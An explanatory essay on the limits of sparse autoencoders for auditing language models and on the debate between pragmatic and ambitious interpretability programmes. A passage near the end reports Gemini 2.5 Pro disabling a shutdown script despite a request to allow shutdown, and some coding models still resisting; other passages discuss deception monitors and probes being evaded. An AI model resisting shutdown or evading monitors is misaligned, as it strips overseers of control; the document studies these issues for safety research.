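Suppose that each image x comes from its factors through some function g, so that x = g(z). The true factors could instead be ẑ = f(z), with x = g(f⁻¹(ẑ)). Each image has the same probability under both accounts, so a method that uses only the images can't determine which is true. A code that is disentangled under one account is entangled under the other.

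For bell-curve factors, f can be a simple rotation. For other distributions, f also has to convert the values to a bell curve and back. For example, if size and brightness are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, f can replace each value with the point on a bell curve that has that fraction of the area to its left, rotate the two numbers by 45 degrees, and convert them back.

| Size | Brightness | Scrambled coordinate 1 | Scrambled coordinate 2 |
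| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.50 |

The two objects differ only in size, but both scrambled coordinates change. Over many objects, the scrambled coordinates are also spread evenly between 0 and 1 and independent of each other, so nothing about them looks wrong.

Disentanglement may still be possible in practice despite the theorem. Locatello and colleagues point out that real data may have structure that a method can exploit if its built-in assumptions fit it. They argue that researchers should state these assumptions openly. In their experiments, they couldn't pick out the well-disentangled models without labels, even when they reused settings that had worked on other data sets.

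### What sparsity adds, and what it leaves open

SAEs make two assumptions that the theorem doesn't. The theorem lets the alternative account use any function to turn factors into images, so the function can undo any scrambling. An SAE's decoder can only add up directions, and its training favors codes in which few features are on.

The effect is easiest to see in the code for colour and size. The small red object has c = 2 and s = 0, so its strengths sum to 2. In the rotated code it has u = v = 1.41, and the sum is 2.83. An L1 penalty therefore prefers the original code for objects that have only one of the two properties. For the large red object the order reverses, because c = s = 2 gives a sum of 4 while the rotated code needs only u = 2.83. If every object is red, large or both, the original code is cheaper on average as long as fewer than about 41 per cent are both. (The rotated coordinate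 v can be negative, so an SAE would need a separate feature for its negative values, at the same cost.)

Sparsity therefore picks out the true code when the true features seldom occur together, but it can pick the wrong one when they always do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that no method based on reconstruction alone can reliably separate two features that are always on together without further assumptions. In the X-ray example, the illness and hospital A's marker always appear together, so an SAE trained only on activations that summarise those whole images might produce one feature for both. The inspector would then never see the two features that she is supposed to tell apart.

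A longer list creates another problem. Suppose an SAE has a feature for red, a feature for large, and room for a third. It can lower the penalty by adding a feature for "large and red", with strength 2.83, and leaving the other two off whenever an object is both. The red feature is then on for small red objects but off for large red ones. Researchers call this feature absorption, because the specific feature has absorbed part of the general one. The first section gave another example, the feature for words beginning with "e" that stays off for "elephant". Absorption could also affect a feature that a monitor relies on. If the SAE has a specific feature for claims about tests, a general feature for false statements might stay off when a model falsely claims to have run some tests.

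Feature splitting, which gave GPT-2 XL's SAE two features for weddings, also becomes more common as the list grows. A larger SAE may have several narrower features in place of one feature in a smaller SAE, and researchers have broken SAE features into more specific ones by training another SAE on them. Absorption and splitting can both lower the loss, so neither is a failure of training. What counts as one feature depends partly on the length of the list, which the researcher chooses.

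### When the true features are known

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tested how often SAEs find the true features when the assumptions do hold. It used artificial activations, each the sum of about 20 directions picked at random from a set of 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The paper then trained four SAE designs with exactly 3,200 features and a target of 20 active, to match how the data was made. Success meant learning directions close to the true ones.

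When every true feature was equally common, three of the four designs explained about 67 per cent of the variance but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, closely matched only 3 of the 3,200. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. TopK keeps a fixed number of features on for every input, while BatchTopK fixes only the average over a batch, and the researchers think the stricter limit left training less room to find alternative codes.

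In a more realistic version, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71 per cent of the variance, but TopK found 43 per cent of the features and the others found 7 to 9 per cent, almost all among the most common.

The artificial features were independent of one another, unlike real ones. But the researchers also ran the four designs on Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's benchmark, whose features are correlated and hierarchical, and the designs ranked in the same order. With the target set at 20 active features, TopK explained 90 per cent of the variance, and its directions had an average similarity of 0.64 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Matryoshka, the weakest design, explained 77 per cent with a similarity of 0.31. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that Matching Pursuit, a more flexible kind of SAE, improved its reconstruction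 by exploiting interference between overlapping directions, without learning the true features.

So good reconstruction is poor evidence that an SAE has found the right list of features. For safety, the bias towards common features matters more than the exact percentages. A feature that is on only when a model detects a real chance to escape would be very rare in ordinary text, and an SAE is least likely to learn rare features.

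### Trained features against random ones

Researchers judge SAEs for real language models by indirect scores. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* compares fully trained SAEs with three versions in which some part stays at or near random values. Each SAE has 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, whose activations have 2,304 dimensions. The table gives the results for one design, BatchTopK, with about 160 features active at a time.

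| Version | What stays random | Variance explained | Probing with one feature | Editing facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | Nothing | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | The feature directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | The directions, which may turn by at most 37 degrees | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | The weights that turn features on | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

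Random guessing gives a probing accuracy of 0.5. The editing test swaps feature strengths between two words, such as "Paris" and "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still report that people there speak French.

A language model labelled the features and then used the labels to predict which texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 90 per cent of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88 per cent for the soft-frozen one. The researchers suggest that the SAEs' size explains much of the probing result, because among tens of thousands of features, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

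The paper's abstract makes the frozen SAEs look slightly better than the table does. It reports 0.69 for probing and 0.73 for editing, against 0.72 for the trained SAE on both, but the 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one. No single frozen version matches the trained SAE on everything. Across two designs and three model layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing.

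The soft-frozen decoder can also learn a good deal about real features, because its directions can turn towards them. A direction that starts at right angles to a real feature and turns 37 degrees towards it ends up with an overlap of 0.6, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.02. The researchers calculate that the chance of any of the decoder's 73,728 directions being able to reach a given real feature exactly is below 1 in 10³¹⁵, but partial overlap is still informative. The soft-frozen scores are therefore weaker evidence than those of the fully frozen versions, which lose clearly on editing but come close on probing.

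The researchers call their findings a critique of how people evaluate SAEs, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". If a random SAE scores nearly as well as a trained one, the trained SAE may have learned little, or the test may be unable to detect what it learned.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) supports the second explanation for some tests. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial data with known features and checked whether the usual scores rose with the SAEs' true quality. Probing scores rose with quality, with rank correlations between 0.48 and 0.87 for concepts that the SAEs had room to learn. But the test was sometimes too easy. With probes on 16 features, almost every SAE scored above 0.99 at detecting single features, although the average similarity between an SAE's directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

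A test based on SHIFT did much worse. It ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true features, below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends against using it or a related test. He also measured how much scores vary when researchers rerun a test on the same SAE. For the one-feature probing test, a difference between two single runs is reliable only if it is at least about 0.035. The gap between the trained SAE and the frozen decoder was 0.029, though that was an average over three runs. Chanin couldn't check the editing test or the automatic labels against known features, because the editing test needs a real model and the labels need real text.

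Both papers leave a problem for people who want to inspect models. The scores can't show that a list of features is the model's own, and better scores may not either, because any score on a real model is indirect evidence.

### Features of a network that has learned nothing

An SAE can also describe the data instead of the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with randomized weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE and used each label to judge whether the right words had been marked in a text.

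In the larger models, labels for features from random networks scored about as well as labels for features from trained ones. The scores fell close to chance only in a control where each word got new random numbers every time it occurred, which removed any consistent link between words and activations.

Heap and colleagues suggest, as one possible explanation, that a random network can give readable features because language itself is sparse, though they don't claim to have settled the question. Each text contains only a few of all possible words, so the vectors that represent words may already be sparse sums, x = Dz, in which the columns of D are directions and most entries of z are zero. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z. This changes the directions but not the sparse strengths z, so an SAE can recover z as well as before. Heap and colleagues also note that a random network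 does compute something, if only by passing on the structure of its input, so an SAE that finds that structure might be describing the network correctly.

An SAE trained on an untrained copy of the X-ray classifier might well have a feature for hospital A's marker, because the marker is in the images. An auditor who finds such a feature in the trained classifier therefore can't conclude from this alone that the classifier has learned to use the marker.

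The result has limits. Random networks scored lower than trained ones in the small Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference in a one-layer model. In an earlier chess study, SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, are not necessarily rare in the way words are. According to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, Marks and other researchers accepted the result but thought the automatic labelling explained part of it.

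The features also differed in how many words they were active on. This range widened in the later layers of the trained models, while most features in the random networks stayed tied to one word or a few at every depth. The labelling score did not reflect this difference, but an auditor can use it, because a feature that responds to an idea across many wordings is less likely to come from the data alone than a feature for a single word.

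### Different runs, different lists

If an SAE found the model's own features, retraining it from a different random start should produce mostly the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random starting values. They matched each feature in one SAE with its closest counterpart in the other, and counted the pair as shared if their encoder weights and their decoder weights each had a similarity of at least 0.7.

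For a layer of Llama 3 8B, with about 131,000 features per SAE, only 30 per cent of the features were shared. The figure was 42 per cent for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with about 33,000 features per SAE. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia 160M, about 35 per cent of the features in any one still appeared in none of the others.

Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well, but its closest counterpart in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. A single run therefore misses features that an inspector could have understood. At 30 per cent overlap, two runs together find 1.7 times as many features as either alone, so each run finds only about 59 per cent of the combined total.

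Agreement depends on the design. SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed with one another more than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of L1 SAEs on GPT-2, with shorter lists, had found more than 90 per cent of features in common. Longer training also helped, while longer lists made agreement worse. It is therefore unlikely that researchers can reach the one true list just by making the SAE bigger. (TopK recovered the most features in the artificial tests, so the design that agrees best with itself isn't necessarily the most accurate.)

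Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, and that people shouldn't treat it as an exhaustive list of the features the model uses.

### Checking every feature, or testing a few

How much this matters depends on how an auditor uses features to judge safety. One plan, sometimes called enumerative safety and close to what Olah hoped for, is to list everything a model can represent and check that nothing dangerous is on the list. This requires the features to be the model's own and the list to be complete, because a missing feature could be the dangerous one. Current SAEs miss features, merge them, leave part of the activations unexplained, and produce a different list on each run. Marks thinks people who expected SAEs to lead to enumerative safety have good reason to be disappointed.

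He never shared that hope. He doubts that exhaustive, highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than the approximate kind, and argues that if interpretability can be useful at all, rough and vague versions should already be useful. He agrees with a commenter who compares SAEs to clustering algorithms, which sort data into groups that aren't defined in advance. Smith and colleagues at DeepMind take a similar view. They see far more structure in SAE features than chance would produce, but aren't sure that a set of "true concepts" exists. They think a decent approximation might be enough to debug a strange failure, or even to detect a model that only pretends to share its developers' aims.

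On this plan, the auditor uses features to suggest hypotheses, which she then tests in some other way. These features needn't be the model's own. For example, DeepMind's question-mark feature pointed to a flaw in the data that the researchers could confirm by reading the requests. An SAE trained on a random network would probably also have had a feature for question marks, and the flaw would still have been in the data.

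The argument depends on the separate test. In Marks's most important cases, no available data can distinguish two models, so the auditor may have nothing to test her hypothesis against. If she switches off the wrong feature, or an absorbed one that covers only part of the concept, the outputs she can see won't reveal the mistake. She can still intervene on the model's internal states, as Anthropic did when it suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition of tests and saw its behaviour change. But if a model behaves well whatever she does to it, she has to rely on the features being right. The rough interpretability Marks prefers is therefore best suited to cases where the auditor has a separate test, and his argument for needing interpretability is weakest in those cases.

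Different audit claims need different things from the features:

| Claim | Must the features be the model's own? | Must the list be complete? | How to test the claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The training data have this flaw | No | No | Look at the data |
| The model does this in some situation | No | No | Put the model in that situation |
| The model has learned to represent this | Yes | No | Compare with a random copy of the network; try new wordings |
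| The model uses this to decide | Yes | No | Change the feature and compare with equally large random changes |
| The model has no representation of this | Yes | Yes | No good test exists |

### Why not finding a feature is weak evidence

Anthropic's comparison of Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot found no feature for deception, and the company was right to find this only mildly reassuring. Such a search succeeds only if the SAE contains the feature, the feature is active at the right moment, its label is correct, and the inspector notices it among hundreds of others. If each condition independently has an 80 per cent chance of being met, the search finds a real feature only about 41 per cent of the time.

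Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) that a model has a certain dangerous feature. Suppose also that the search never reports a feature that isn't there. The table shows how likely she should think the feature is after the search finds nothing.

| Chance that the search would find the feature if it existed | Probability of the feature after finding nothing |
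| --- | --- |
| 8% | 9.3% |
| 41% | 6.2% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

The 8 per cent in the top row is roughly the share of true features that most SAE designs recovered in the more realistic artificial test. At that rate, a search that finds nothing should barely change the auditor's mind. The rate is probably lower for rare features, and dangerous features are likely to be rare.

A positive finding doesn't have this weakness, because it gives the auditor something specific to test. She can look for new texts that should turn the feature on, change the feature and see how the model responds, or ask the model questions she wouldn't otherwise have thought of. If the finding turns out to be an artefact of the SAE, she has lost some time, whereas relying on a feature's absence that is an artefact may lead her to approve a dangerous model.

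An auditor can learn more from a search that finds nothing if she measures how often the search succeeds. She can plant a known feature in copies of the model, run the same search on them, and use the success rate in place of the guesses above. That rate is probably too high, because planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones. She can also combine the feature lists from several SAEs, though nine runs on Pythia 160M still hadn't found all the features. Where examples of the dangerous behaviour exist, a probe trained on them would be a useful cross-check, since it doesn't depend on the SAE having a feature for that behaviour.

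## What weak task results should mean for research priorities

An auditor learns more from a search that finds nothing if the search was likely to find a real feature. The same reasoning applies when people decide whether to keep working on a research method that failed a test.

### How much a failed test should count

The numbers in this example are invented. A funder thinks there is a 0.5 probability that a certain method helps people audit models. Researchers give it a probing test, in which a classifier built on the method has to beat ordinary classifiers, and it loses. She thinks a method that helps auditors would lose such a test 60 per cent of the time, and a method that doesn't help them would lose 90 per cent of the time. Her probability should fall to

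(0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.40

Now suppose the researchers had run an auditing test instead, in which people use the method to look for a hidden fault. She thinks a method that helps auditors would fail this only 20 per cent of the time, and a method that doesn't would again fail 90 per cent of the time. After a failure, her probability should be

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18

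A useless method is equally likely to fail either test. The auditing failure counts for more only because a useful method would seldom fail that test, so the weight of a failure depends on how well the test tracks the goal. A 60 per cent chance that a useful method fails the probing test is plausible, since a good interpretability method should often lose on the easily detected problems that Marks, in *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects*, leaves to ordinary machine learning.

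The funder would have learned more from a win on the probing test than she did from the loss. A useless method wins only 10 per cent of the time and a useful one 40 per cent, so a win would have raised her probability that the method is useful from 0.5 to 0.8. This fits Marks's emphasis on wins in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*.

People who accept the same test can still disagree afterwards, because they started with different probabilities:

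| Probability before the test | After a failed probing test | After a failed auditing test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.47 |

The disappointing results of 2025 therefore couldn't have settled the dispute on their own. That year, one long-standing critic of the field called them entirely foreseeable, while people who began as enthusiasts could reasonably remain hopeful.

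Real auditing games are weaker tests than the one in the example, because researchers plant the faults. If a useful method would fail such a game half the time, a failure lowers the funder's probability that the method is useful only to 0.36.

### Related failures

Two failures count as two pieces of evidence only if they are independent. Suppose the method fails a second probing test. If the funder treats the two failures as independent, her probability that the method is useful falls from 0.40 to 0.31. But if the second test uses the same SAEs on the same model, a method that failed the first test will probably fail the second whether or not it is useful, say 90 per cent of the time if it is useful and 95 per cent if it is not. Her probability then falls only to 0.39.

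Many of the negative results on SAEs share models or authors. The DeepMind study of harmful requests, the comparison on 113 data sets and AxBench all relied mainly on Google's Gemma 2 models, and Nanda was a senior author of the first two, which both tested probing. A failure at steering still adds evidence to a failure at probing because steering is a different use, but another probing failure on the same model adds much less.

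Smith and colleagues did not consider any one negative result a strong reason to change their minds. They called their own probing results disheartening but insufficient to justify a change of direction, and members of the team disagreed about how much those results should count. Nanda said he had drawn on several kinds of evidence, including the failed tasks, the scarcity of good uses, and faults visible without comparison to a rival method, such as absorption and missing features. These faults are at least partly independent of the probing results, since people find them by examining the features themselves.

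The team also found it "unexpectedly hard" to decide how much any result should count. A single success or failure may be due to the choice of task, and even several successes may not justify the resources needed to train SAEs and develop the technique. A method's research priority therefore depends on how likely it is to be useful, how valuable success would be, what resources it requires, and how many people are already working on it.

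### What a strong baseline shows

Marks draws two possible conclusions from cases where an SAE does well on a task but someone then finds a simple method that does just as well. One is that the SAE's success was less impressive than it seemed, so it is weaker evidence for SAEs. The other is that tasks where interpretability beats ordinary methods are rarer than people thought, so interpretability as a whole matters less. How much weight each conclusion deserves depends on the kind of simple method used.

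In the 2025 auditing game about a hidden objective, semantic search over the training data (searching by meaning instead of exact words) was a good baseline. Marks takes this almost entirely as evidence that interpretability is less needed, because people can understand training data without it more easily than he had thought.

He treats the flaws that probes found in data sets differently. Looking at what a probe responds to is arguably a form of interpretability, so this result mostly credits another interpretability method instead of SAEs. When an obvious method that doesn't involve interpretability does better, he thinks people should almost always lower their estimate of the whole field's value.

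By this rule, much of the evidence against SAEs also counts against other interpretability methods. Prompting won in *AxBench*, and helpers that only prompt the model won in *AuditBench*. The result from the probe for harmful requests counts the same way, since nobody examined the probe's direction. The gradient methods in *Pando* are an exception because they use the model's internals, and their success suggests that some kinds of interpretability work better than others.

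At least one researcher, a member of the DeepMind project, drew this broader conclusion. He wrote in the same exchange that he had lowered his estimate of interpretability in general and now worked mostly on evaluations and on other uses of models' internals. Another participant largely agreed with Marks but still thought that interpretability was worth pursuing. He argued that people can answer many questions about why a model does something by prompting it or reading its written reasoning, but that this may not remain true of future models. Better baseline performance on today's models can't refute that argument.

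### The pragmatic programme

After the results on harmful requests, DeepMind's team moved most of its effort away from SAEs. Smith and colleagues said they would study the differences between versions of a model, models that researchers had deliberately made deceptive, and models that reason at length before answering. They still expected SAEs to help with puzzling failures, and they were open to returning to SAE research if someone made progress on the main problems. They advised people still working on SAEs to find out why SAEs fail at tasks instead of concentrating on the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction. They also suggested looking for SAEs that take much less compute to train, since the savings may justify lower quality if an SAE is only a rough way of sorting activations.

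Later in 2025, Nanda told the 80,000 Hours podcast that he had been won over by probes, which he called simple and boring but effective. He wanted to combine several methods, each adding some confidence that a system is safe. According to Wiblin, who interviewed him, Nanda thought the most ambitious vision of the field was probably dead.

That December, in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda announced a broader change in the team's work, from reverse-engineering whole networks to safety problems on which researchers can measure progress. Each project starts from a goal that matters for the safety of future AI, such as finding out whether a model is secretly working against its developers. The researchers then choose a proxy task on today's models. If success at the task wouldn't convince them that they were closer to the goal, they look for another task. As in the funder's example,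 the test should track the goal.

The team's regrets about SAEs explain this emphasis. It spent much of 2024 improving how well SAEs reconstruct activations using few active features, and later judged that it had learned little in the first six months about whether SAEs could make activations readable. Perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but was unrealistic, and nobody knew what a smaller error implied about what people could do with the SAE. The team learned far more from experiments with tasks.

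It gives the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as another example. The team would once have predicted that SAEs would make it easier to suppress an abstract concept such as being tested, but in that audit SAEs did no better than ordinary steering.

The programme also tells researchers to try simple methods first. In one of the team's investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, worked through maths problems in a computer terminal. The instructions warned that the machine would shut down when the model asked for its next problem, and the model could reach the script that carried out the shutdown. Sometimes it disabled the script, even after a request to allow the shutdown. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether to finish the problems or to obey. They changed the instructions to say that the shutdown took priority, and the model then always complied.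 They never needed to look inside it. (Other researchers later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally still resist under the clearer instructions, so the explanation may not hold for every model.)

Curiosity-driven research still has a place, but with a time limit. Researchers pick a setting that resembles future systems in important ways, which for this team generally excludes toy models and very small language models. They explore freely for a period fixed in advance, often two weeks, and then look for a task that their findings make possible. If they can't find one, the team recommends dropping the project or extending it once.

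Despite weak task results, the separated features of SAEs remain a tool for discovery. The team thinks researchers who already know what they are looking for are better off building a data set about it than using SAEs. It credits SAEs with discoveries such as the finding that a model represents whether it knows facts about a named person or thing. The team also warns against relying too heavily on a proxy task. A lie detector that responds only to sentences such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a benchmark and miss real deception.

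### The ambitious programme

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao replied to the change at DeepMind. He thinks the purpose of research is to make big bets with big payoffs, and that the payoff from fully understanding neural networks is hard to beat. His comparison with a debugger explains why. He was speaking for himself, but OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits*, which introduced the weight-sparse models, also called the work "a very ambitious bet" and said it has a long way to go before it explains the company's most powerful models.

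Gao disagrees that ambitious work lacks feedback and proposes two kinds of measure:

- Feature quality: researchers write an explanation of when each feature is active, use the explanations to predict the activations, and put the predictions into the network in place of the real values. If the explanations are right, the network should work about as well as before.
- Circuit faithfulness: researchers claim that a small circuit explains some behaviour, and then disturb the rest of the network in ways that shouldn't matter if the claim is true. If performance drops, the circuit is incomplete or wrong.

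To show progress, he compares the weight-sparse models with a circuit that researchers found in 2022 for one simple behaviour of a language model. That circuit had more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. The weight-sparse models need about half a dozen channels and neurons for behaviours of roughly similar complexity. He acknowledges that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because the older circuit came from an existing model while his team trained new ones to be readable.

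It is harder to say how good a score on such measures has to be. Suppose a network has a loss of 2.0, a crude guess based on word frequencies has a loss of 6.0, and the network's loss rises to 2.4 when explanations replace its activations. The explanations then recover (6.0 − 2.4) / (6.0 − 2.0), or 90 per cent, of the network's advantage over the crude guess.

*How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a dialogue published soon after *Towards Monosemanticity*, gives a reason to doubt that this figure is high enough. One participant estimated that explanations recovering less than about 98 per cent of GPT-4's performance would leave a model no better than GPT-3.5. The missing 2 per cent could contain everything GPT-4 had learned beyond GPT-3.5, including whatever made it more dangerous.

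Another participant replied that GPT-4's advantage may come from a few crucial places that researchers could study separately. He pointed out that replacing activations puts a network into unfamiliar states, so the test itself may cause some of the loss. He granted that he would be notably less optimistic if the field needed 99 per cent.

Researchers can therefore tell whether they are improving on Gao's measures, but not how much improvement an auditor needs. His measures are better than reconstruction error in one respect, because they test whether human-readable explanations account for what the network does. But nobody has shown that a higher score on them helps anyone find a fault, which is what DeepMind's team would require of a proxy task. Gao also argues that a result under a stricter measure may look no more impressive than an older result under a looser one, so researchers have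 little reason to attempt it unless the field rewards rigour.

One reader of Gao's post argued that the pragmatic approach is limited. If developers use a probe to detect deception and keep changing the model until the probe stops reacting, they may end up with a model that still deceives without triggering the probe. With a deeper understanding, they could find the cause of the deception and correct it. The same reader wanted the field to pursue both programmes, and called an approach promising if it could produce results in ten years.

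DeepMind's team doesn't think it has to wait for complete understanding, partly because very powerful AI may arrive soon. It suspects that networks contain some readable structure, which explains the main causes of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It wants to find out how much people can do with the readable part.

The choice between the two programmes depends on numbers that nobody knows. Suppose full understanding would be worth 100 units and a useful but partial tool would be worth 5. If the partial tool has a 50 per cent chance of success, its expected value is 2.5 units. Full understanding is then the better bet if it has a 3 per cent chance of arriving in time, but not if the chance is 1 per cent. Few people could defend an estimate precise enough to distinguish these cases, which is a good reason for the field as a whole to fund both programmes,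 though each team still has to choose.

### Does planning for impact prevent discoveries?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, objected to how the pragmatic programme chooses projects. He thinks people who reason from the impact they want, and from what could produce results within ten years, tend to steer away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. Ngo made a similar argument in 2023, using electricity as his example, but granted at the time that too many junior safety researchers were probably choosing interpretability.

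One critic objected in 2023 that Ngo's argument would protect any line of research from scrutiny. Another argued in 2025 that most progress comes from modest steps, so people who think such steps can reduce the risk should usually prefer them. A third pointed out that curiosity also drove much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Ngo replied that early AI researchers had tried to understand thinking, but the field put this aside when it began to pursue measurable scores with ever larger networks.

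Bau (2025) made a related case in *In Defense of Curiosity*, at a workshop soon after DeepMind's announcement. Around 1600, glassmakers on the Venetian island of Murano were making lenses for spectacles, which changed people's lives. In 1609 Galileo used such lenses to build a telescope. The Venetian Senate valued it for spotting distant ships, but Galileo also pointed it at the sky, for no practical reason, and saw the moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity, because it is a second example of intelligence that people can take apart.

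One of Bau's readers objected that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been working on the great scientific questions of his time. Bau agreed and revised the passage. The revised story is closer to DeepMind's position because Galileo had a definite question and an observation that could help answer it. Unlike DeepMind's position, though, it doesn't require the answer to have a use.

The historical examples include only successes and leave out the curiosities that led nowhere. More recent cases from interpretability are better evidence. Orgad and colleagues point to a 2021 study that interpreted certain layers of language models as a kind of lookup table, which prompted later work on editing the facts that models store. They also report that the discovery of induction heads, the parts of a model that help it learn from examples in its prompt, influenced the design of Mamba, a newer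 kind of network. Neither case involved an SAE, so they are stronger evidence for exploratory interpretability than for separated features.

Interpretability research seems to rarely change how people train, design or evaluate models. Orgad and colleagues cite an analysis which found that most citations to interpretability papers credit them with ideas, not with changes of this kind. They accept Bau's point that nobody knows in advance which techniques will be useful, but still want the field to keep track of what its insights make possible.

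Weak task results bear only on how much of the money and effort meant for safety should go to separated features. They don't affect Bau's case for studying what thinking is, or the use he considers most important, which is helping people learn what AI systems know, as the chess grandmasters did.

### Can a task measure understanding?

In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a 2026 critique, Yogesh argues that the field now judges research in two ways: by whether it reveals something real about how a model works, and by whether it improves a chosen result, such as the rate at which deception is detected. Yogesh accepts that both matter, but expects the second to crowd out the first because an improved number is easier to recognise as progress. Researchers who look inside models also need more resources than rivals who only use prompts. If both groups are judged on the same results, the projects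 that survive will be those that performed best, whether or not they taught anyone anything.

Yogesh's main example is the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in English. A reader can't tell which part of an activation led to which part of the description, so in Yogesh's view the tool doesn't explain the model. And since descriptions can be false, the tool may also fail for safety uses.

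DeepMind's team had anticipated part of this objection. It argued that a proxy task can itself test understanding, and gave the auditing game with a hidden objective as an example. A task can also be a simple prediction that researchers derive from their explanation and then check, as Gao and colleagues did when they predicted the bracket error from a circuit.

This answers Yogesh only in part. The most successful tools in *AuditBench* found planted behaviours without looking inside the model, so their users learned what the model does but not how. An auditing game rewards both kinds of knowledge equally, so it won't protect research on how models work if prompting is an easier way to win. Requiring researchers to predict what will happen when they change a particular part of the network would protect that research better, because nobody can do this reliably from the model's outputs alone.

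Looking inside a model takes more resources, which is a fair consideration for a developer who has to choose a tool today, but it may also be a reason to support a young method temporarily. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* compared this to industrial policy, in which a government subsidises an industry before it can compete. He was happy to support methods that looked promising, as long as people cared about the final comparison. He also thought research should have either an empirical measure of its usefulness or a clear argument for why it will be useful later, and he worried about projects with neither.

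Some researchers use a task only at the end of a project. According to DeepMind's team, Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic, which worked on the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, follows its curiosity until it understands a behaviour, and then often uses a task to check the result. Lindsey is wary of relying on tasks earlier. DeepMind's team regards his group as unusually successful at exploratory work, but doubts that most researchers could work well without a time limit.

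### Where the effort went

These arguments took place while the field was growing quickly, from a handful of researchers to hundreds in about five years, according to Wiblin. Potts wrote *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a 2025 meeting on the field's next five years, which Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organised. He called this an awkward time for the field, because success stories were multiplying while many outsiders remained sceptical or dismissive. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* listed pragmatic interpretability as a separate research agenda.

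Laboratories and companies have since taken different directions:

- DeepMind's team works on proxy tasks with simple methods first, and keeps SAEs for discovery.
- OpenAI researchers have pursued readable circuits in weight-sparse models, which the company presents as a complement to other safety work, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).
- Anthropic has used several approaches at once. In 2026 it introduced natural language autoencoders and also used SAE features for monitoring.
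- Goodfire has shifted from SAEs towards studying the geometric structure of activations, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, a 2026 podcast episode with two of its researchers. They also described an early method for reducing a model's false statements, which uses probes during training.

SAE research also continued. Much of the 2026 work described in earlier sections tests SAEs against artificial data, random versions or real tasks, which is close to what DeepMind's team had asked for. It is much less clear how many people switched approaches, since public statements mostly show what team leaders value.

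Results have changed researchers' minds in both directions. Before the disappointing results of 2025, SAEs had made a well-known critic of interpretability more optimistic that it could work, though he still disagreed with the field's priorities. DeepMind's team then became less optimistic about SAEs, and Marks became less optimistic about SHIFT.

Funders have begun to ask for interpretability tools that outperform simpler methods. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposals* (2026) offered $300,000 to $1 million, over one to three years, for new ways to detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer them towards truthfulness. The foundation wants tools that outperform baselines and generalise to realistic uses. It describes the programme as a pilot and says that signs of meaningful progress may lead to a significantly larger investment. Its separate programme on trustworthy AI offered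 up to $5 million per project.

A small pilot with the possibility of more money is a sensible way to fund a method that has a low but real chance of being useful, because the funder learns more before committing a large sum. SAE features have done worst against simple methods in detection and steering. A method whose real strength was finding faults that nobody had thought of could easily fail a pilot that tested only those uses, and the funder should then lower her estimate of it only a little.
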